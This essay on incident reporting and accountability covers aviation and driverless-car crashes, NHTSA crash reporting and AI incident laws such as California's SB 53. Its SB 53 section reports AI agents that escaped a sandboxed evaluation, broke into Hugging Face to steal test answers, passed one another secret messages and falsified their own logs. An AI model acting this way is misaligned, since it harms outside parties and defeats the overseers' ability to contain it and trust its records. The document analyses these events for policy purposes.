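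Each of the three companies received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. For Air France and Airbus, that is less than 1,000 euros per death, which can't deter much by itself, though the damage to their reputations may. French investigators published their final report on Flight 447 in 2012, so the safety lessons were available before the courts ruled. Many aviation safety groups oppose such prosecutions because they expect witnesses to become less candid. That is plausible, but it supports protecting witnesses' statements more than it supports shielding Airbus from prosecution.

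### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022) summarises the investigations' findings in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change, it could no longer use its record of her earlier movements to predict where she was going. This is close to the fault in the imaginary taxi.

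The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. It then waited one second, as designed, in case the alarm was false. Even after that, it was not designed to brake hard if a crash was imminent, because Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, which would probably have prevented Herzberg's death. Police calculated that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to clear the car's path.

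The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for about a third of the trip, and her phone was streaming a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had no system for checking that the remaining person was paying attention.

The NTSB said that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor safety oversight had contributed. Macrae looked further into the reasons by collecting 48 public documents, identifying 24 patterns of risk in them, and grouping the patterns under five headings.

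| Source of risk | Number of patterns | An example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 4 | New software could go onto public roads with few safety checks |
| Organisational | 5 | Nobody had the specific job of managing the safety of the tests |
| Technological | 5 | The software delayed its response to hazards to make the ride smoother |
| Epistemic | 5 | The cars produced near misses faster than staff could review them |
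| Cultural | 5 | Staff could not stop the tests if they thought the cars were unsafe |

Some of Macrae's evidence supports the case against blame. Before the crash, Uber staff had no channel for reporting safety concerns without risking punishment, and journalists found that some had been afraid to speak up. A few days before Herzberg died, a manager recommended sharing details of safety incidents more widely within the company.

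Of the 48 documents, 18 came from the NTSB's investigation, 7 from Uber and 23 from the press. Much of the evidence about Uber's culture came from journalists who had obtained internal emails or spoken to employees, and Macrae cautions that some of the reporting is contested. So even this unusually thorough no-blame investigation left out things an outsider would want to know. Richards and colleagues point out that most AI incidents have no official investigation at all, which makes an analysis like Macrae's impossible.

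Now suppose that no one had been accountable for the car, because an anonymous developer had written its software and the company that put it on the road had dissolved. Investigators would still have the wreck, the road, the safety driver and perhaps some recorded data. They might work out that the software had kept reclassifying Herzberg, but they would have trouble finding out why it waited a second before reacting, or whether anyone had noticed the problem in earlier tests. Uber's seven documents would not exist, and journalists would have few employees to call.

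Unlike a frightened pilot, a machine has no career to protect, so a good recorder could capture every lost track without anyone having to confess. But somebody has to install the recorder, keep the data, explain what they mean and change the software. The NTSB can only recommend changes, so if the developer has vanished, a regulator may have no remedy except to ban the car.

None of the no-blame systems described here has had to work under those conditions. Their success is a reason to protect people who report mistakes, and perhaps to keep investigators' conclusions out of court, but it isn't evidence that a city can safely allow cars to drive with no company responsible for them. Britain's planned investigators for automated vehicles would likewise work alongside companies that are legally responsible.

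### The nearest human

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so the courts never decided how much the company should pay. In 2019 a prosecutor concluded that Uber was not criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) had already used Vasquez's case as an example of the moral crumple zones that Danaher mentions. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology by shifting blame to the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened.

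One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. Fewer people heard that the plant's managers had ignored trouble with a clogged filter, or that the control room had given the operators the wrong impression.

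Elish also uses Flight 447 as an example. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, suddenly in manual control, stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. She thinks the crew took blame that partly belonged to the design of the automation. The French appeals court has since gone to the opposite extreme, calling Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash.

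Vasquez is a harder case because watching the road was her job. Reason's test is whether other people would have done the same in her position. Most would probably not have streamed a television show, but many would have stopped paying close attention after hours alone in a car that mostly drove itself. A human-factors expert writing on Visual Expert argues that she should not have faced charges, because some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. One can think Vasquez was careless and still find it odd that prosecutors charged only her, when Uber had disabled the brakes and removed her colleague.

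Blaming the operator leaves the software unrepaired and can also end an inquiry early, because a distracted driver seems like a complete explanation. A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel, so the nearest person to blame might be a remote operator supervising several cars at once, or a cyclist the taxi hit.

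## Crash reporting for self-driving vehicles

When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, no federal rule required the company to report the crash to NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly at the time, from journalists, the police or companies that chose to report them.

The early warning reports that Congress introduced after the Firestone recall were little help in tracking crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the reports don't show which vehicles have automated driving, arrive only every three months, and include a death only if someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. A company that operates driverless taxis but doesn't manufacture anything doesn't have to file them. NHTSA filled these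 gaps in 2021 with its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

### Who has to report, and what

The order applies to 106 manufacturers, software developers and operators that NHTSA has listed by name. The list usually also names a person at the company, often the chief executive or the top lawyer. Car owners, dealers and unlisted companies have no duty to report. NHTSA can add companies only if it knows they exist. If an anonymous developer gave away driving software that people installed in their own cars, NHTSA would have nobody to serve with the order.

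NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash is reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company can't leave one out because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The company must also report a crash that its vehicle contributed to without touching anything, such as when a self-driving taxi brakes for no reason and a van behind it swerves into a cyclist.

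| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag opened | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle had to be towed | Report | No report | Five days |
| More than $1,000 of property damage | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
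| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report | None |
| A near miss | No report | No report | None |

The taxi company would have five days to report the crash that broke the cyclist's hip, counted from when it receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car itself, a news article or a lawsuit, and the company may not delay its report until it has verified the facts. If it reports late, incompletely or untruthfully, it risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

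Near misses are the most important omission. If the taxis lost track of forty cyclists and by luck hit none of them, NHTSA would receive no report. Pilots, by contrast, send NASA thousands of reports a month, many of them about errors that hurt nobody. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses because they would increase the reporting burden. That concern is reasonable for a fleet that brakes hard hundreds of times a day, but the decision means the agency usually has to wait for a collision to learn of a problem.

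### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports in spreadsheets that anyone can download. They include the company, the vehicle model, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and the company's narrative of the crash. The agency removes the exact date and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy.

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company can ask the agency to keep three entries confidential:

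- the version of the driving software
- whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for
- the narrative

The agency's chief counsel decides whether each request is justified, but the entries stay hidden in the meantime. The company is supposed to bracket only the words in the narrative that need protection. Through 2025, Tesla withheld almost all of its narratives, while Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, let the public read its own.

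If the taxi company redacted its crash narrative, as Tesla has, a cycling group could read that a taxi turning right had hit a cyclist in October and that someone had gone to hospital, but not that the cyclist had just passed behind a parked van. Other companies would need that detail to check their own software. NHTSA would still see the full narrative, so redaction hampers learning by outsiders more than by the regulator.

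One argument for confidentiality is that a company may write more frankly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read the report. In aviation, NASA removes the names from reports and still publishes the hazard. The order has no such step, so a redacted narrative leaves out information without replacing it.

### The 2025 changes

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. Before that, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to file an update within ten days. They also had to report every automated driving crash, however minor, and driver assistance crashes that led only to a tow. They had to file a monthly report even if nothing had happened.

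NHTSA says the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often started several days later. Most companies contact the agency right away about particularly noteworthy crashes. The longer deadline therefore probably does little harm, as long as companies preserve the evidence in the meantime.

A change to the rule on duplicate reports may matter more. A driverless taxi can involve a carmaker, a software developer and an operator, and all three used to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA found that the extra reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. But an independent second report can reveal something the first left out, and under the new rule the carmaker may never write one. Each company remains responsible for making sure that somebody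 reports the crash, which addresses the problem of many hands much as NHTSA's answer about the concrete mixer does.

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on about 9,600 reports and updates, down from 31,319 hours under the previous version. At its estimate of wages, that is a modest saving of about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $14,000 per company.

### What applies in December 2026

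The 2025 version still applies. Its term runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so it will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it.

The order also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to clear their forms with the White House budget office. The budget office last approved it in March 2023, for three years. On 4 March 2026, NHTSA (2026) announced that it would ask for a three-year extension. By late May, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) described the request as a "reinstatement", which suggests that the old approval had lapsed. Under the Act, nobody has to answer a federal form that lacks a valid approval number, so a company that failed to report during a lapse might have had a defence. At least some companies kept reporting. *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving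 system*, in The Machine Record's public register of AI incidents, lists a crash that the start-up Avride reported for May.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent rule. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reported the plan when the order was still due to expire in April 2026, and the law firm Sidley noted that the rule might widen what companies have to report. In May 2026 the agency still described the rule as planned, and it does not seem to have published a proposal since. A permanent rule would be harder to drop, because NHTSA can let an order expire by doing nothing but generally has to publish its reasons and invite comments before it repeals a rule.

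### What the numbers can't show

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Without mileage, crash counts can mislead. Suppose one taxi company reports 40 crashes over 10 million miles and another reports 10 over 1 million. The second company has fewer crashes but crashes two and a half times as often per mile. Anyone comparing driverless cars with human drivers has to get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the companies. California requires companies that test there to report their annual test mileage, so collecting it is possible.

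Manufacturers also don't learn of some crashes. A driverless taxi company monitors its fleet closely and usually knows about a crash at once. Driver assistance systems are mostly in privately owned cars, and some record very little. If an owner doesn't mention that the system was on, the manufacturer may never find out and then has nothing to report. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data will appear to have more crashes than one whose cars don't, even if its system is safer.

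NHTSA's order gives companies a small incentive to know less, because it requires them to report what they learn but not to look for further details. The agency could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum standard for recording, as aviation authorities do with flight recorders.

Crash totals from before and after June 2025 are not comparable, because the new reporting thresholds exclude some minor crashes. Companies also report before they have checked the facts, so an early report can be wrong about whether anyone was hurt or which kind of system was driving.

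NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, a more modest purpose than measuring safety. For early warning, a rough report within days can be more useful than an exact one a year later.

### Sixteen crashes in Texas

The Avride case shows how an early warning can lead to a recall. Avride's cars have carried Uber passengers in Dallas since December 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat who can take over. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, cites reports under the Standing General Order for all 16 crashes. It lists no public complaints and no reports from the older early warning system. Without the order, NHTSA might not have noticed a pattern.

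NHTSA staff watched a video of each crash. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes mostly damaged property, and one allegedly caused a minor injury. The agency thought the cars might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

The rest of the story is in the recall report that Avride filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026).

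| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January to 26 March | Avride releases three software updates that restrict how its cars change lanes |
| 27 April | The last of the three has reached every car |
| 6 May | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 26 June | NHTSA demands details of the incidents |
| 7 August | Avride answers, after reviewing the incidents together with its records of near misses |
| 13 August | Avride's safety board decides that the old software had a defect it must report |
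| 19 August | Avride files a recall covering 223 vehicles |

Avride had therefore finished the main repair nine days before the investigation began. The investigation made the company review its crashes as a group, decide that they amounted to a defect, and say so publicly. Avride was installing another update, which warns the employee in the car of a possible collision, and aimed to finish by the end of August.

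This is close to the worry that a company could repair its software without telling anyone. Avride had changed its software three times, and it filed a recall only after NHTSA demanded an explanation. It may have treated each crash as a separate bug and honestly missed the pattern. Avride filed within five working days of the board's decision, but it had written the repair by April and arguably should have recognised the defect then. NHTSA did not accuse the company of filing late in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026).

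NHTSA's and Avride's records differ on the number of incidents and the software affected. NHTSA's opening document lists 16 crashes and 16 separate reports (one of them in three versions), while Avride's recall report refers to 21 incidents. NHTSA may have added five by the time it sent its June demand. NHTSA's letter refers to software versions before the January update, but Avride's report covers all versions before a July release.

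Other developers would learn little from the recall report about how to check their own cars. Avride attributes the fault to "scenario-dependent constraints" and says the software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence", but doesn't explain why. Avride owns every affected car, so it had no customers to notify, and the people its cars hit would have to come across the recall themselves.

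Avride has said that its incidents have steadily declined relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record. That may well be true, but the order doesn't collect the mileage data outsiders would need to check it. They can still see whether Avride keeps reporting the same kind of crash.

### What Cruise left out

Avride's reports seem to have been accurate enough for NHTSA to act on, but Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, filed an inaccurate one.

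On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, and the taxi tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The woman was still underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

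Cruise described the collision but not the dragging in the report that NHTSA then required within a day. It also left the dragging out of its ten-day update. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met the California Department of Motor Vehicles on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate.

Cruise's staff tried to show officials the video that day. Quinn Emanuel found that they intended to play it without explaining it, and that nobody mentioned the dragging. It also found that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for a crash that a human driver had started. The department says it saw only the footage up to the first stop. It learned of the rest from another government agency,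 asked for the whole video, and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and recalled the software on 950 cars in November. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine senior employees and about a quarter of its staff.

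The financial penalties came later and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services. In September 2024 it paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to closer supervision for at least two years. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if it met their conditions. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel's report had blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and had not found that employees set out to mislead regulators. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

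Fines of about $2.1 million can't have meant much to Cruise, which had received more than $10 billion from General Motors. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. It never recovered its driverless taxi business in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

Cruise did not tell the whole truth at first, despite the threat of these penalties, and the order did not expose the omission. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, and people outside Cruise knew what had happened to her. A false report about a crash without witnesses might have gone unchallenged.

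But each later step depended on having a company to act against. The department could insist on the full video because Cruise needed its permits, and prosecutors could obtain an admission because Cruise could be charged. If an anonymous operator had sent NHTSA the same misleading report, nobody could have demanded the video or punished the lie. Other reports would also be less reliable, because a company is more likely to report an embarrassing fact if it could lose its business for leaving it out.

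### Choosing who answers in advance

California could act quickly against Cruise because the company already held permits there. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, a company has to become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations, which addresses the problem of the start-up with $4 million in assets. Cars that carry no one able to take over also need a licensed operator.

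While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. She must still keep the car insured and take over when it issues a proper request. Rafaela Vasquez, by contrast, was prosecuted after the Tempe crash. An injured cyclist would normally claim from the car's insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

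The Act also makes it a crime for the authorised company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information it has to provide, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. It separately creates independent inspectors to carry out no-blame investigations. Few other laws combine prosecution and no-blame investigation so deliberately. Under the Act, prosecutors would have dealt with Cruise's omission, while the inspectors worked out why the taxi tried to pull over.

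Britain's system is mostly untested, because the government planned to bring the Act fully into force only in the second half of 2027. The system's success will depend on whether officials refuse authorisation to weak companies and withdraw it from dishonest ones. The Act can do little about software that no company has submitted for authorisation, beyond making it illegal to let that software drive.

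In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice carries no fine, and critics thought the law too weak. But the company has to pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. Given what happened to Cruise, a company may well worry more about its permit than about a traffic fine.

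The notices also record information that the federal order doesn't collect. NHTSA would not receive a report of an illegal U-turn that didn't cause a crash. If the department compares the notices, a series about the same illegal turn could reveal a software fault before it injures anyone.

### Blocked ambulances

California's law also requires driverless car companies to provide an emergency telephone line and to let emergency officials direct their cars away from an area. Federal regulators have had no specific rule for keeping driverless cars out of emergency crews' way. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency noted that human drivers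 who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) notes that NHTSA's letter named no companies or incidents. Local media had reported in May that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building.

A car that delays an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed under the order's definition, even if the patient dies. Regulators have to learn of such cases from the fire service, the police or the press. That works fairly well for fire engines, whose crews can complain to city officials, but less well for a cyclist who brakes hard to avoid a taxi and rides home.

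NHTSA told the developers to make the problem a priority and said it would call them to meetings by the end of the month. Nine days after the letter, Campbell (2026) reported in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that Zoox, another driverless taxi company, had issued a recall. Zoox was probably preparing the recall before the letter arrived, so the timing doesn't prove that the letter caused it.

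Recalls of whole driverless fleets have become fairly common. Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they sometimes crossed lane lines near intersections. As with Avride, the company had already updated every car it was using on public roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs. That recall was Waymo's second in two months, after one over flooded roads, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

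A fleet with many recalls isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with none, because its operator may be better at finding faults or more willing to report them. The recalls do show that regulators can get a fault on record when a company owns the cars, controls the software and wants to keep its permits.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes NHTSA's plans to set performance requirements for driverless cars, with objective tests so that manufacturers can tell whether their vehicles pass. The agency hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until then, it will mostly discover that a car can't handle a situation, such as a fire scene, after the car has driven into it.

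## Incident reporting for other AI systems

A company whose driverless taxi hits a cyclist must report it to NHTSA within five days. Until 2026, few American companies had a similar duty if their chatbot or hiring software harmed someone, so most of what the public knows about such failures comes from journalists.

The AI Incident Database, which is modeled on aviation's accident databases, collects these news stories. When Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. The incidents include Tesla crashes, scams that use cloned voices, and a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

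News stories usually report who was hurt but rarely explain why the software failed, so since 2023 the database's editors have looked for public statements in which the organisation that built or used the system acknowledges the incident. Only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had any response. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements of the kind the editors wanted. The rest were mostly remarks to journalists or reactions from victims, schools and politicians.

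Even the official statements explained little. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a security company published one after its patrol robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to improve but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

### Known companies that do not answer

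One might expect companies to answer more often when everyone knows who they are. In the database, the opposite seems to be true.

| Who built and ran the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response |
|---|---|---|
| One known organisation did both | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody knows who did either | 9.4% | 29% |

These shares imply that about 4 percent of the incidents in the first row had a response, compared with about 15 percent in the second. The responses in the second row came from other people, not from the anonymous developers. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Parents organised, the police investigated and politicians proposed new laws, which together account for 21 tagged responses. The police never recovered the images, which made it hard to trace who had made them.

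The figures therefore show that a company can be identifiable and still say nothing, because it has no obligation to answer, not that anonymity leads to better explanations. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents that drew a response and in which one organisation built and ran the system that harmed its users. In three of them, authorities used existing laws, such as those on trading or data, to hold the organisation to account. Most of the other four responses were insubstantial. Microsoft wrote a blog post about Tay, but when its software harmed another organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. These are only a few cases, but they fit Bovens's account, in which the questioner needs some power over the person who has to answer.

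When one company builds a system and another uses it, each can say the other is responsible. After a hospital found that software for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust the model themselves. Richards and colleagues found no responses from the big technology companies in cases where other businesses had built products on their language models.

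The database is a biased sample, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and volunteers submit only a small fraction of them, nearly all in English. A few prolific editors have submitted hundreds of reports each. A company may also have answered a victim or a regulator privately, which the database would not show. The percentages are based only on what people noticed and recorded, so they don't measure how often AI systems cause harm or how often companies explain it.

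### The new duties to report

Several laws now require some AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act instead covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
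|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
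| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each country |
| Who sees the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | In practice, probably from December 2027 |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The amendment does not seem to directly postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. But Article 73 probably binds nobody for now, because the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty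 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Once it applies, Article 73 will go further than the American laws in one useful way. The provider will have to investigate the incident, and will not be allowed to change the system before telling the authorities if the change could affect a later inquiry into the cause. For the systems it covers, this addresses the risk that a software update will destroy the evidence.

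California's reports will tell the public very little. The text of the law on Counsel Stack requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 2027 it must produce an annual summary with the names removed.

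Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where the public can also report incidents. This could help when a developer is anonymous or doesn't report an incident, but the office doesn't have to review public reports, only those from developers. The penalty, which O'Melveny says the state's attorney general can seek, applies to large developers, so a small company that trains a frontier model seems to risk much less by not reporting.

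### The first test of SB 53

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had tried to cut them off from the internet. AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

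A California official told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The reason is probably the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The definition is identical in California, New York and Illinois, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, is separate from the immunity bill.

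The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the increased risk would be the hardest condition to meet, since the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

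They object that a developer has to settle these questions before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help settle them. NHTSA avoids the problem by asking about simple facts, such as whether a car hit a cyclist. A comparable rule for AI developers might require a report whenever a model gains access to another organisation's computers without permission.

A report under SB 53 would also have left out most of what other developers needed to know. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the law does not require a developer to answer, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

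No other results are public yet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether companies have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report them, though the first annual summary may help.

Companies have disclosed a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI later published six more reports of worrying behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. But Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best for incidents that a company is willing to discuss or that a victim has already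 noticed.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law failed its first test by that standard, but the failure prompted proposals to fix it. OpenAI has called for a stronger law, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet law, but California has passed laws to create a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.

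### Investigators by invitation

Much of the detail about the Hugging Face attack comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. They reported in August that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

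An AI agent has no career to protect, but it may still be an unreliable witness because it may tamper with its records if doing so helps it finish a task. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) notes that existing logs were built for debugging and do not establish who wrote each entry, what order the entries were written in, or whether any are missing. It proposes that each agent sign its messages cryptographically and that a separate recorder store them so that any changes can be detected. The method assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, an assumption that a secret message board would violate. The EU will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but it has postponed that requirement along with others.

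OpenAI set strict limits on the investigation. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. The public therefore learned very little about the managers, although it learned a lot about the agents. An investigation with similar limits would have excluded most of what Macrae found out about Uber, such as why nobody had the job of managing safety.

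Evaluators have since obtained better terms. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

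These arrangements could reveal problems before they hurt anyone, which a lawsuit can rarely do. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. But AI companies can choose their evaluators or stop having them, which banks cannot do with examiners. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also hesitate to publish something embarrassing.

### Lawsuits over users' deaths

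A chatbot can contribute to a death without triggering a report under SB 53. If a teenager kills himself after months of conversations with one, the developer probably hasn't lost control of its model in the law's sense, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. In two such cases, information became public because the families sued.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, that October. Her complaint included parts of the conversations, which showed a romantic attachment and discussions of suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing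 the terms, so no trial will test the allegations or make the company's internal documents public.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the system never ended a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Raine misused the product and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

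The families found the conversations quoted in both complaints on their sons' devices or accounts, so they did not need discovery to obtain them. Suing gave the families a reason to publish the material and made it harder to ignore. The plaintiffs chose which conversations to include, and no court has ruled on whether either chatbot caused a death.

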